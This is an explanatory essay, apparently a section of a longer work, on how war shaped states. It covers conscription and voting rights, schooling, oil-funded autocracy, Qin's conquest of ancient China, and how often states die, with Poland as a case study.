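Other countries conscripted men for decades without giving them much say in government. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription, which the rich could not buy their way out of, to 1813 in Prussia, 1873 in Japan, 1874 in Russia and 1953 in China. Prussia weighted votes for its own parliament by the taxes people paid until the revolution of 1918. Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a lost war and a revolution. Japan gave all adult men the vote only in 1925, in peacetime. China has never held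 competitive national elections under its communist government. In the United States, Black soldiers served in both world wars, yet most Black citizens in the South could not vote until the 1960s.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues help explain these differences in *Martial Origins of Democracy*. They compared many countries and found that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. They found no link between conscription and other kinds of democratization. The wartime effect makes sense if the bargain depends on effort, because a peacetime conscript only has to obey. It also suggests that long peacetime conscription, as in Russia or Japan, gave ordinary men little leverage.

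Extending the vote may also have made armies larger. Onorato and colleagues found that, after accounting for wealth, railways and other factors, democracies mobilized a little over one percentage point more of their population than other great powers did. A government that can more easily call up voters has less reason to fear extending the vote widely.

The main rival explanation is fear of revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government would have felt. They found robust evidence that such threats led to wider suffrage and some evidence that war did. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used worldwide data and similarly concluded that the poorer classes fought their way into representative institutions. The two causes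 are hard to separate in 1918, when millions of men had weapons and training and several governments had just lost a war. The German emperor had promised electoral reform in Prussia in 1917 to keep the population behind the war, but the reform came only after a revolution.

Women's suffrage fits the military argument less well, since few governments conscripted women. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele finds that in 44 per cent of the countries that enfranchised women, they gained the vote gradually, after some men had it. She argues that politicians in these countries supported reform when they faced competition and expected women to vote for them. In another 28 per cent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage. War could even delay women's suffrage. *One Question at a Time* (Calder 2024) shows that American towns with higher casualty rates in the Civil War were less likely to petition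 for it in the following years.

### Schools

Most mass schooling came before poor people could vote, so they can't have demanded it as voters, although it looks like another benefit that people might have won in exchange for service. In Europe and Latin America, central governments began to intervene in primary education about a century before democracy, on average. Across the countries that have ever become democratic, about 70 per cent of children were already in primary school just before the transition to democracy.

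Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* that many governments built public school systems to teach obedience. Frederick II of Prussia made primary schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763. He wanted village teachers to educate children enough that they would "neither steal nor murder", but worried that children who learned too much would run off to the cities to become clerks. Historians have often linked the decree to military rivalry because the Seven Years' War ended that year, but Frederick had approved similar plans in 1754, after a period of peasant revolts and before the war began.

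Paglayan tested the idea on civil wars, using school enrolment figures for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. In the long run, a civil war raised enrolment by about 11 percentage points, from a pre-war level of around 20 per cent. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Politicians argued that schooling would improve the morals of the masses and so prevent another rebellion, which suggests that the schools were not a concession to the rebels.

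This does not rule out military motives. Paglayan accepts the evidence that wars between states also led to education reforms in nineteenth-century Europe. A government preparing for war may want soldiers who are loyal as well as literate. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reproduces the summary of a theory by the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni that includes both persuasion and material benefits. In this theory, when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites provided more public goods and took less for themselves, but also tried to make the population more uniform.

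The difficulty for Tilly's argument is that a service can reach the whole population without anyone having bargained for it. Schools designed to produce obedience may have made later bargaining harder. The Chilean elites were responding to the threat the poor posed to the state rather than to what the state needed from the poor.

### Rulers who can do without taxes

Oil can be used to test the other half of the bargain, which concerns taxes. A rentier state lives largely on income from abroad, such as oil profits, rather than on taxes. According to rentier-state theory, its ruler doesn't have to accept limits on his power in return for revenue. He can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces the demand for change, and he can pay for patronage and police to suppress whatever demand remains.

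Oil-rich countries are less democratic on average, but oil may not be the reason. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods to see whether they became less democratic as their resource income grew. For some measures, their data went back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as this income rose.

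Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that for most of those years governments had hardly any oil money. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

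Andersen and Ross also object to an argument based on 53 resource-reliant states, most of which had become somewhat more democratic over time. The relevant comparison is with countries without oil, which had moved much further toward democracy, leaving oil producers behind. When Lall reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data using a statistical method for filling in missing values, the results supported Andersen and Ross. The most persuasive part of their reply is the timing, because the theory is about the money rulers control rather than the amount of oil in their countries.

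If oil income helps autocrats, losing it should hurt them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, examined 36 countries where oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was becoming more democratic in those decades, but even relative to the general trend among these countries, their scores on a democracy index rose by about 9 percentage points within fifteen years. Government revenue fell after the peak, while pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. The producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Scores had been flat relative to the trend before the peaks, which makes it less likely that some other event caused the rise.

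Oil seems to affect established democracies differently. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, estimated the effects of resource dependence on autocracies and democracies separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence made an autocracy less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. They mention Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States, whose citizens could already monitor and remove their governments when oil revenue became important.

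An invented example shows how much this can matter over time. Suppose each year 2 per cent of autocracies become democracies and 1 per cent of democracies become autocracies. Eventually about two-thirds of countries will be democracies. If oil halves the rate at which autocracies become democracies, the share settles at half, even though democracies are no more likely to fail.

The finding that dependence on resources does not endanger democracies is less certain than the finding about autocracies. The data contain only 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, and few of the democracies depended heavily on resources, so a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

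### Do rights outlast the need for soldiers?

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that in earlier times democracy quickly collapsed once elites no longer needed citizens to defend them. Ancient Athens, whose poorer citizens rowed its warships, is an ambiguous example. Its democracy ended in 322 BCE, when Macedon defeated Athens and imposed a property qualification and a garrison. Because a foreign power ended it, the case doesn't show whether Athenian elites would have done so themselves once they no longer needed the rowers.

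The end of the mass army is a more recent test. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) note that conscription has declined steeply around the world since the end of the Cold War. France phased it out by 2001 and Germany suspended it in 2011. None of these countries took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Recent declines in democracy do not closely follow the end of conscription either. Democracy has weakened in Hungary, which ended conscription in 2004, but also in Turkey and Russia, which kept it.

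Taxes on the rich have lasted less well. The top rate of income tax in the United States fell from 94 per cent at the end of the Second World War to 28 per cent in 1988. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, another review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, supporters of progressive taxes found themselves on the defensive as memories of the mass wars faded. Slow growth, inflation and the ease of moving money abroad may also have contributed to the cuts, most of which came well after the wars.

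A likely reason for the difference is that people who have the vote can use it to keep it. A politician who proposes to disenfranchise half the electorate must face those voters at the next election, and courts and parties have their own reasons to object. A high tax rate gives its beneficiaries no such power, and a legislature can lower it in an ordinary budget. Wiens and colleagues' result on oil fits this explanation, because institutions that predated the oil money gave citizens a way to protect those institutions.

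But half a century is a short time to judge by, and governments still need their citizens, though less than before. Those that no longer conscript still depend on workers, whom they tax more heavily than any early modern king could have. Even Norway, the usual example of a democracy that oil wealth did not undermine, taxes its people heavily and conscripts both women and men.

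## What happened when competition ran to its end in ancient China?

In ancient China, a crowded system of states shrank over five centuries until one state had conquered all the others and formed a single empire. None of Europe's great powers ever did this.

*State Formation and Bureaucratization* (Chen 2024) cites records of about 148 states in the Spring and Autumn period (770–481 BCE). Their rulers nominally held their land from the Zhou king, who had lost real power after an attack by outside tribes in 771 BCE. The rulers in turn gave fiefs to relatives and ministers, who taxed their own land and led their own troops. Only 22 states survived into the Warring States period (480–221 BCE), and seven dominated it: Qin, Qi, Chu, Yan, Han, Zhao and Wei. Han, Zhao and Wei came from Jin, whose great families divided it among themselves in 453 BCE. Qin conquered the other six states between 230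 and 221 BCE, and its king took the title of First Emperor.

For most of this time states balanced against one another much as Waltz would have expected, and he mentioned the period as evidence that competing states grow alike. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, by the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui, lists the failed bids for supremacy. Qi led an alliance that checked Chu in 656 BCE, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. Qi defeated Wei when Wei attacked its neighbours in the mid-fourth century, and an alliance crushed Qi in 284. A statesman in that year could reasonably have believed that no state would ever conquer all the others.

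### Shang Yang's reforms

In the early fourth century BCE Qin was a weaker power on the western edge of the system and had lost valuable land along the Yellow River to Wei. Its new ruler, Lord Xiao, invited foreigners to suggest how to restore its strength. The invitation drew Gongsun Yang, a nobleman from the tiny state of Wey who had failed to get ahead in Wei. He became chief minister and carried out two rounds of reform, in 356 and 350. He is better known as Shang Yang, after the estate he received as a reward. When Lord Xiao died in 338, Shang Yang's enemies accused him of plotting rebellion and had him executed, but Qin kept his reforms.

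The fullest account of Shang Yang's reforms comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than two centuries later. In his version, Shang Yang grouped households into fives and tens whose members had to report one another's crimes or share the punishment. He also put appointed magistrates in charge of counties, rewarded soldiers with rank and land, and standardized weights and measures.

Pines (2024), in *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang*, considers the system of ranks the boldest of these reforms. Most men could earn a rank whatever their birth, and the lower ranks went to soldiers who cut off enemy heads or to rich men who gave the state grain. A rank entitled its holder to a set amount of land and slaves to help work it, and let him buy his way out of some punishments. It could also lead to a post in the army or the administration. Hereditary nobles lost their monopoly on power,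 and the state now decided each person's place in society.

Pines warns that Sima Qian's biography of the reformer Lord Shang contains legends. The *Book of Lord Shang* has several authors, and one chapter mentions events from almost eighty years after his death. Most of the datable chapters come from his lifetime or the generation after it, but they mainly defend the reforms rather than describe them fully.

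Since the 1970s archaeologists have found documents that Qin officials used. At Shuihudi, in central China, a local official was buried around 217 BCE with copies of the laws. At Liye, farther south, a county office left thousands of records in a well. Yates (2013), in *The Qin Slips and Boards From Well No. 1, Liye, Hunan*, describes a case in which a district official recommended two men as village head and postman, and the county's assistant magistrate quickly intervened because the appointments broke the rules. Household registers from the town's moat list each household head's rank, wife, children and slaves, and identify some heads as leaders of a group of five.

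The documents confirm collective punishment too. Under a law from Shuihudi, a man who falsely claimed an old-age exemption from service was fined two suits of armour. The village head who failed to report him owed one suit, and each household in the man's group of five owed a shield. Other excavated laws show that a son normally inherited a rank one or two steps below his father's, so a family had to keep earning its position.

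Most of these records date from a century or more after Shang Yang, so they prove that Qin had such institutions but not that he introduced them. Sima Qian himself dates household registration to 375 BCE, before Shang Yang arrived. The best evidence from Shang Yang's time concerns measures. A bronze measuring vessel of 344 BCE bears his name and defines its capacity in cubic inches, and the First Emperor's officials later engraved the edict of 221 BCE on it.

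### Did war destroy the aristocracy?

Kiser and Cai (2003), in *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China*, ask why a partly bureaucratic administration appeared in Qin about two thousand years before European states had one. They combine the bellicist theory with agency theory, which studies how someone in charge gets subordinates to do what he wants. A ruler wants officials he can choose, supervise and dismiss. Aristocrats who treat offices as family property oppose this, and they are usually strong enough to succeed. In China, prolonged war had weakened the aristocracy. By Kiser and Cai's count, a war was in progress in about 75 per cent of the years between 722 and 222 BCE. War had also led to better roads, a supply of trained and disciplined men, and a model of bureaucratic organization.

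The sociologist Dingxin Zhao (2004), in *Spurious Causation in a Historical Process*, objects that the great wars came too late to have caused the main wave of reform, which was over by about 350 BCE. Of the twenty wars of the Warring States period with more than 20,000 reported casualties, fifteen took place between 317 and 256. Zhao also argues that earlier wars had strengthened aristocrats in Jin, because its rulers gave them much of the conquered land. The aristocrats reduced the rulers to puppets and then fought one another. Jin conquered seventeen states in the seventh century BCE but only three between 592 and 453. The three families that finally divided Jin knew from experience that strong aristocrats could make a ruler powerless, so they appointed officials whom they could control. Wei, one of their new states, then used its strength to expand, which pushed its neighbours to reform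 too.

In a reply to Zhao, Kiser and Cai point out that five of the six states they examined began to reform after large-scale war started in 405 BCE. This is a weak answer, since one of the five, the state of Zhao, began its reforms only two years into that period. Their better answer is that centuries of smaller wars can ruin an aristocracy as thoroughly as a few very large ones. They add that the new rulers of Wei had been aristocrats but now had the interests of rulers, and that a strong aristocracy would hardly have given up its privileges.

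The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. In 514 BCE six of Jin's great families destroyed two others, and the victims' land became ten counties under appointed officials. War enriched some aristocrats and wiped out others, and the survivors, who had taken power from Jin's rulers, had good reason to prevent anyone from doing the same to them. Fear of rivals at home may therefore have started the reforms in Jin's successor states, with competition abroad helping to spread them.

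Chen's data complicate the picture further. In the Spring and Autumn period, states surrounded by stronger powers, such as Zheng and Song, created hardly any counties, while the aggressive states of Jin and Chu created many. Chen explains this with a model of the choice between a lord who owns his district and an official who works for a salary. Either will die if he fights and loses. If he spends *m* on troops and the enemy has strength *e*, his chance of winning is

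P = m / (m + e)

Suppose that a district yields 100 a year, that the enemy's strength is 25, and that an official would receive 36 of the 100. A lord defending the district does best by spending 25, which gives him an even chance of holding it. The official has less to lose, so he spends only 5 and has one chance in six. But the official is more willing to attack, because he loses his job if he refuses to march, while a lord who stays at home keeps his land. If each would keep 36 per cent of the plunder, the lord will attack an enemy of the same strength only if the plunder is worth about 350. An official with poor prospects elsewhere will attack even if there is almost no plunder.

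The model predicts that a ruler will grant land to lords on dangerous frontiers and appoint officials where he wants to attack. Among 95 districts in Jin and Chu, those on the border were 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to be fiefs, and those next to a strong enemy about 40 points more likely. The creation of a county was also associated with about a quarter more attacks at distances of 51 to 150 miles. The sample is small, and the evidence on attack is less direct because Chen does not know which district's troops fought in which battle. But the frontier result is a problem for Hintze's early theory that an exposed border leads a ruler to centralize, because rulers in Jin and Chu often responded to danger by giving land away.

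### Why Qin won and no European state did

Hui compares the Chinese system from 656 to 221 BCE with Europe from 1495 to 1815. She distinguishes "self-strengthening reforms", which let a state draw men and money directly from its own population, from "self-weakening expedients", which raise both through middlemen. Qin's rulers appointed officials by merit and gave land to registered men, whom they taxed heavily and conscripted. The French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed from financiers and sold public offices.

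Borrowing, selling offices and hiring mercenaries let European rulers field armies quickly but made the next war harder to pay for. Lenders took over future taxes, buyers of offices kept part of the revenue, and mercenaries mutinied when their wages were late. Even the strongest European states therefore had trouble winning decisively or holding what they won, and the weaker ones survived. As Ertman also found, kings could not easily get rid of these arrangements later.

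Hui adds that competition spread these practices from France to its rivals. States were copying methods that weakened everyone who used them, whereas the compulsion argument assumes that they copy whatever makes their rivals stronger. A state did not suffer the full effects of its weakness as long as its enemy had the same one.

Qin's diplomacy mattered as much as its administration. Before 356 BCE it had started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. From then until 221 it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those. Its enemies formed an alliance in response only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The six other powers fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, which Qin encouraged with bribes and false promises. In 312 BCE it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed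 over only six. When an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin in 247, Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and the king dismissed him.

These stories come largely from ancient texts that celebrate clever schemes, so some may be embellished. The war counts are better evidence, and they show that Qin rarely faced all its enemies at once.

Revolutionary France finally adopted conscription and direct rule, and Napoleon came close to dominating Europe. But allies supplied half of the 600,000 men he raised against Russia in 1812, and several of those allies later changed sides. Qin reportedly raised 600,000 men from its own population to conquer Chu, though that figure may be inflated. All the Warring States together had perhaps 20 million people, while France had about 25 million. Napoleon also faced Britain, which could borrow cheaply and pay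 his enemies to keep fighting. Hui counts Britain's public credit as a self-strengthening reform because it rested on a capable tax administration.

### How much did geography matter?

Terrain cannot explain why China's independent states disappeared when they did, because many had existed on the same terrain for centuries before 221 BCE. A common explanation is that seas and mountains protected Europe's states, while China's plains made conquest easier. Hui replies that the lands Qin united also had large rivers and mountain ranges, which had helped separate states to form there, but this does not prove that these barriers were as strong as Europe's. No Chinese power had anything like the English Channel, without which Napoleon might have defeated Britain as he defeated Prussia. Terrain may better explain which state won. Mountain passes guarded Qin's heartland from the east, and its conquest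 of Sichuan in 316 BCE gave it rich farmland that most of its rivals could not easily reach.

Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, focus more on how China's unity changed the effects of war than on why China was united. Between 1000 and 1799, Europe had an average of nearly 85 sovereign states and China had 1.5. Europe had 856 recorded land conflicts and China had 1,468. Most of Europe's were between states, but more than 65 per cent of China's were rebellions and civil wars. Over 80 per cent of China's foreign conflicts were with steppe nomads.

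In Europe, a rich man who disliked his taxes could threaten to move to a neighbouring state. A ruler with enemies on several sides needed to keep him, so he might offer political representation in return for revenue. A Chinese emperor's subjects had nowhere comparable to go, and he could use the danger of rebellion to justify more coercion. This argument fits Tilly's point about bargaining, but it starts more than a thousand years after Qin's victory and takes unity as given. A single large threat from the steppe may help explain why later dynasties reunited the country, but it does not explain Qin's original conquest, because the states Qin had to defeat lay mainly to its east and south.

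### Reform did not save the others

Qin's rivals had also adopted practices that made Qin strong. Wei began its reforms around 445 BCE, about ninety years before Shang Yang's in Qin, which borrowed heavily from them. Chu, Zhao, Qi and Han had also carried out important reforms by 355 BCE. In Waltz's terms, these states fell by the wayside even though they had emulated.

One reason is that a reform gives a state an advantage only over states that have not adopted it. Another, according to Hui, is that Qin did not stand out as the greatest danger until 284 BCE, when all its rivals except Zhao had already suffered severe defeats. Badly defeated states have the strongest motive to reform further but the least means to do it. Qin made recovery harder by killing defeated soldiers in large numbers.

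Zhao had the best chance of stopping Qin. It built up an independent cavalry in 307 BCE, but used its new strength to take land from weaker neighbours and agreed not to interfere when Qin invaded Chu in 279. When Qin attacked Zhao itself in 262, Zhao held out for two years before losing most of its army. By 257 Qin held about half the territory in the system.

Reform probably did help states survive longer. Zheng fell to Han in 375 BCE and Song fell to Qi in 286, and each had created only one recorded county. But both lay between larger powers, so better administration might not have saved them. According to Sima Qian, Wey, the small state where Shang Yang was born, lasted longer than any of the great reforming states, surviving as a harmless dependency of Qin until 209 BCE.

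### After the last rival

Qin had built much of its government to defeat other states, and after 221 BCE no state of comparable strength was left. But the First Emperor continued to mobilize his subjects for frontier wars, roads, walls, palaces and an enormous tomb. Hui argues that taxes and labour service became so heavy that people had little to lose by rebelling. The emperor died in 210, revolts spread the following year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206.

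Sima Qian reports that the first rebels were conscripts delayed by rain, who expected to die for arriving late. Under the laws from Shuihudi, people who were late for labour service received only a reprimand or a fine, and rain cancelled the call-up. Soldiers may have faced harsher rules, or the law may have changed by 209, but these laws are a reason for some caution about the old view that the dynasty fell because it executed people for every offence. Many rebels also wanted their old kingdoms back. Their leader, Xiang Yu, came from a family of Chu generals, and in 206 he divided the empire among some eighteen kings.

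Competition therefore returned for four years. Liu Bang, a former minor official of Qin, won and founded the Han dynasty. He fought from Qin's old heartland. Sima Qian says that when Liu Bang's troops entered the Qin capital, an aide went straight for the government's maps, registers and laws.

Excavated Han laws of 186 BCE confirm how much the Han dynasty took over from Qin. Both had statutes on forwarding official documents. Han law also graded thefts by the value of the stolen goods, with thresholds in multiples of eleven coins. Yates cites the explanation that Qin had fixed the price of a standard roll of cloth at eleven coins. The Han also kept counties, household registers and ranks.

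The Han emperors did not keep direct rule everywhere. Liu Bang governed the west through appointed officials but left more than half the empire to kings, who were first his allies and later mostly his relatives. The dynasty took firm control of the kingdoms only after several kings rebelled in 154 BCE. With no rival state pressing on them, emperors could leave land to other rulers, and they centralized in response to threats from inside the empire.

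The reforms most closely tied to war lost their purpose more gradually. Han emperors handed out ranks to ordinary men on festive occasions, which made a rank worth much less than when a man had to take an enemy's head to earn it. In 30 and 31 CE the dynasty abolished the regular military training of farmers, who were of limited use against mounted nomads and might use their training in a revolt. Magistrates still governed the counties, because an emperor without foreign rivals still had to collect taxes and prevent rebellions.

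## Do states that fail to keep up disappear?

The compulsion argument works only if states that fall behind are often conquered, as Qin's rivals were, or at least suffer badly in some other way. The American political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of how often states die and why. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. This definition includes countries that are conquered and those that join a larger neighbour by agreement.

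### How often states die

Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816, the year Fazal's *State Death* begins, have since disappeared. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she writes that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, or a little over forty in total. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. The world had about a third as many states then as now, so a state's risk of dying was roughly 0.5 per cent a year.

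After 1945, violent state deaths almost stopped. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, but Iraq held Kuwait for only seven months in 1990–91 before an American-led coalition drove it out. Powerful countries kept invading weaker ones, usually to change the government rather than the border, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a "tenuous" relationship between power and survival. If states died because they had fallen behind, the weak should have died much more often than the strong. Location mattered more than power, and buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain strength and a better position. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can trust the other to do so. Korea was a buffer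 state until Japan, which had fought China and Russia over the peninsula, annexed it in 1910.

This finding is a problem for the compulsion argument, because if power does little to help states survive, a practice that makes a state more powerful may not help it much either. The finding is not conclusive, though, because standard measures of power count things like soldiers, steel and population, and can miss how well a government uses what it has.

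The death rate also depends on what counts as a state and as a death. Fazal counts Paraguay in 1870 and Iraq after the American invasion of 2003 as deaths because occupiers took control of both, although neither disappeared permanently. Lists based on diplomatic recognition omit many places that Europeans conquered. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab that many Indian leaders took as recognition, but it never opened diplomatic missions there and later annexed all three. The Asian Review of Books review of *Before Colonization*, a book on non-Western states by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, mentions Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863).

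Such states probably died more often than Fazal's figures suggest, and more often because they had fallen behind. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, report that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries the central governments of China and Iran collected annual revenue per head worth well under five days of an unskilled worker's wages, while many European states had already reached 10 to 20 days by the late eighteenth century. They conclude that this gap made it very hard for Asian states to resist European armies. However, China and Iran both kept their formal independence.

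### Poland

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth is the standard example of a state that disappeared because it failed to reform. It was larger than France and had about 12 million people. Its nobles elected the king, and a single deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament, and void everything it had passed. Russia, Prussia and Austria took parts of the country in 1772, Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three divided the rest in 1795. The historian Jerzy Lukowski notes that after the first partition many observers thought the Poles had only themselves to blame.

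The Commonwealth was weak. According to *The Army of the Commonwealth*, a page from the Wilanów Palace museum in Warsaw, it had roughly 18,000 soldiers in the eighteenth century, while in a war Prussia could field 200,000, Austria 280,000 and Russia 350,000. At the end of the century, its central government still collected less than five days' wages per person in revenue, compared with 10 to 20 in Prussia and Austria.

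Karaman and Pamuk offer an explanation for Poland's low taxes. They studied twelve European states between 1500 and 1800 and found that war raised revenue more under representative governments in urban countries and under authoritarian governments in rural ones. Merchants had reasons to cooperate with a central treasury, and an assembly helped them organize. Landowners relied on their own power over the peasants and tended to resist central taxation, so an assembly helped them block it. Poland was rural and had a very strong assembly. But by Karaman and Pamuk's classification so did Austria, which raised less revenue than it might have and still became one of the powers that partitioned Poland.

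Poland's neighbours had also worked to keep it weak. Russia guaranteed the laws that the Sejm passed under pressure after the first partition, which gave it a pretext to intervene if the Poles changed them.

The Poles did try to reform once Russia was busy with wars against the Ottomans and Sweden. The Sejm that met from 1788 to 1792 voted for an army of 100,000, taxed the income from nobles' estates and made an alliance with Prussia. In May 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the right of any single deputy to veto legislation and made the throne hereditary. Russia made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792. In April a group of Polish magnates met in Saint Petersburg and, with Catherine the Great's backing, declared their opposition to the constitution. About 98,000 Russian troops invaded in May, when the Commonwealth had about 70,000. Prussia refused to help its ally and then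 joined in the second partition. The third partition followed a failed uprising in 1794.

Poland lost its first provinces before it reformed, but the final attacks came after it had roughly quadrupled its army in four years. The reforms helped to provoke those attacks, because Russia could no longer have managed a Poland that was able to tax and vote. Russia might have taken more land eventually in any case. Still, the sequence shows a danger that the compulsion argument leaves out. A state that starts to reform late may be at greatest risk before the reforms pay off, when its neighbours can see that it is growing stronger and are still able to stop it.

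### How fast selection works

Suppose that states without some useful practice die at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, and states with it at half that rate. If *a* is the first rate and *b* the second, the odds that a surviving state has the practice grow like this:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^((*a* − *b*)*t*)

The odds double every ln 2 / (*a* − *b*) = 0.693 / 0.0025 years, or about 277 years. If one state in ten has the practice at the start, the odds are 1 to 9. After 277 years they are 2 to 9, so about 18 per cent of the surviving states have it. Selection alone would take about 1,760 years to bring the share to nine in ten.

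The rate of 0.5 per cent is realistic. It matches Fazal's figures for 1816 to 1945. Tilly counted about 200 political units in Europe in 1500 and 25 in 1918, which is also a net fall of 0.5 per cent a year. This net fall is only a rough guide to deaths, because some units merged peacefully and new ones replaced others. Even in ancient China, where the number of recorded states fell from about 148 to one between 770 and 221 BCE, the rate was only about 0.9 per cent a year.

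The assumption that the practice halves the risk of death is more doubtful. If power and survival are only loosely related, the real difference in death rates may be smaller and selection even slower. But the formula counts every state equally, so it can underestimate how fast a practice spreads over land and people if the states that have it conquer large territories.

Selection alone could raise the share of states with a practice from one in ten to nine in ten within a century only if the annual death rate of states without it were about 4.4 percentage points higher than that of states with it. States without the practice would then last little more than twenty years on average. Neither Europe nor China lost states at anything near that rate over any long period. When most states in a system change within a few generations, as the Warring States did before 350 BCE, the main cause must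 therefore be emulation or their rulers' domestic motives.

Even when selection is slow, a ruler can be frightened into copying a practice that helps states survive. If 0.5 per cent of states die each year, a king who reigns for thirty years has about a 14 per cent chance of seeing his own state die. Adopting the practice would cut that to about 7 per cent, which many kings would think worth a quarrel with their nobles. But the choice depends on how the king judges the danger, and he may overrate it or decide that the quarrel is the greater risk.

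### Why weak states survive

Since 1945 governments have widely accepted a norm that states should not take territory by force. The United Nations Charter prohibits it, and so did the founding documents of regional bodies such as the Organization of African Unity. In a 2001 article, the political scientist Mark Zacher traced the norm partly to liberal democracies, which came to see conquest as a cause of major wars and a violation of self-determination. Fazal puts more weight on self-interest, since some governments want no more land, some value stability, and others fear punishment. The United States, which had finished its territorial expansion, did much of the enforcement.

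Legal recognition may protect a state even when its government controls very little. Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg argued in 1982 that Africa's weak states persisted because other countries treated them as sovereign, whether or not they could govern. Somalia kept its place in the United Nations after its government collapsed in 1991, while Somaliland, which broke away that year and has governed itself since, has received hardly any recognition.

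In *How States Die*, Lemke counts places like Somaliland as "territorial contenders" alongside recognized states. Death rates after 1945 appear to have fallen more for the contenders than for sovereign states, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reports in a note on the book. If recognition were the main protection, the rates should have fallen more for sovereign states. Perhaps recognized states had less room to improve, or perhaps the norm made governments more reluctant to redraw any border. Lemke also finds that defeat in war raises the risk of death, so the older mechanism has not vanished.

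Allies can protect a weak state too, as Kuwait's did, although Poland's alliance with Prussia shows that an ally may not honour its treaty. Nationalism makes conquest harder to sustain. By Fazal's count, about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, and resistance by people who rejected their new rulers was an important predictor of whether a state returned. Poland, which was partitioned earlier, returned in 1918. Conquest is also less profitable than it was, since a country can buy its neighbour's oil or invest in its factories without governing it. Nuclear weapons have made a large war far more dangerous.

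Safe borders also remove much of the pressure to build a strong state, as Herbst argued about Africa. Fazal gives the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who did not need a strong army to defend his borders and so could concentrate on enriching himself.

### Is the protection eroding?

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and tried to take over all of Ukraine in 2022. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, calls the norm against conquest a pillar that is "now crumbling". Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, point to Donald Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims. Trump also talked of annexing Canada and Greenland and suggested that Ukraine give up land to end the war. If the norm depends on American enforcement, as Fazal argued in her book, a change in American preferences could bring conquest back.

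Some evidence suggests that one violation makes another easier to accept. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang found that Chinese survey respondents prompted to think about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified. However, this shift in opinion does not show that a government would be more likely to invade.

Ukraine also shows how hard it has become to eliminate a state. Russia is much stronger, yet it failed to take Kyiv, and in 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine's territory. Ukrainian resistance and foreign weapons explain much of this. Elsewhere, since 1945, conquerors have mostly taken small pieces of land. Dan Altman's *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* shows that later conquests were more likely to involve peripheral places such as islands.

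Most borders also have few challengers. In 2025 about 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states had either never disputed territory or had settled their last dispute at least twenty years earlier. Only 24 pairs, about 7 per cent, had an active dispute that had involved threats or force in the previous twenty years. Latin American governments reopened no settled border during the Second World War, when conquest was common elsewhere. A weaker norm against conquest would therefore most endanger the neighbours of a few ambitious powers, and for most other countries state death is likely to remain a remote danger.

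### Penalties short of death

A state can lose provinces, rank or control of its own policy and still exist. States suffer such losses far more often than they disappear, and the losses may be enough to force a government to change.

Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, found that the Ottoman central treasury never collected more than three days' wages per head in the years they could document between 1523 and 1788. The population paid much more than that, but in the eighteenth century about two-thirds of the net revenue went to tax farmers, financiers and high officials. After the failed siege of Vienna in 1683, the empire lost much territory, and the government responded by selling lifetime rights to collect particular taxes. This brought in money quickly, but the treasury often could not recover these rights when the buyers died, and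 by the later eighteenth century revenue was falling again.

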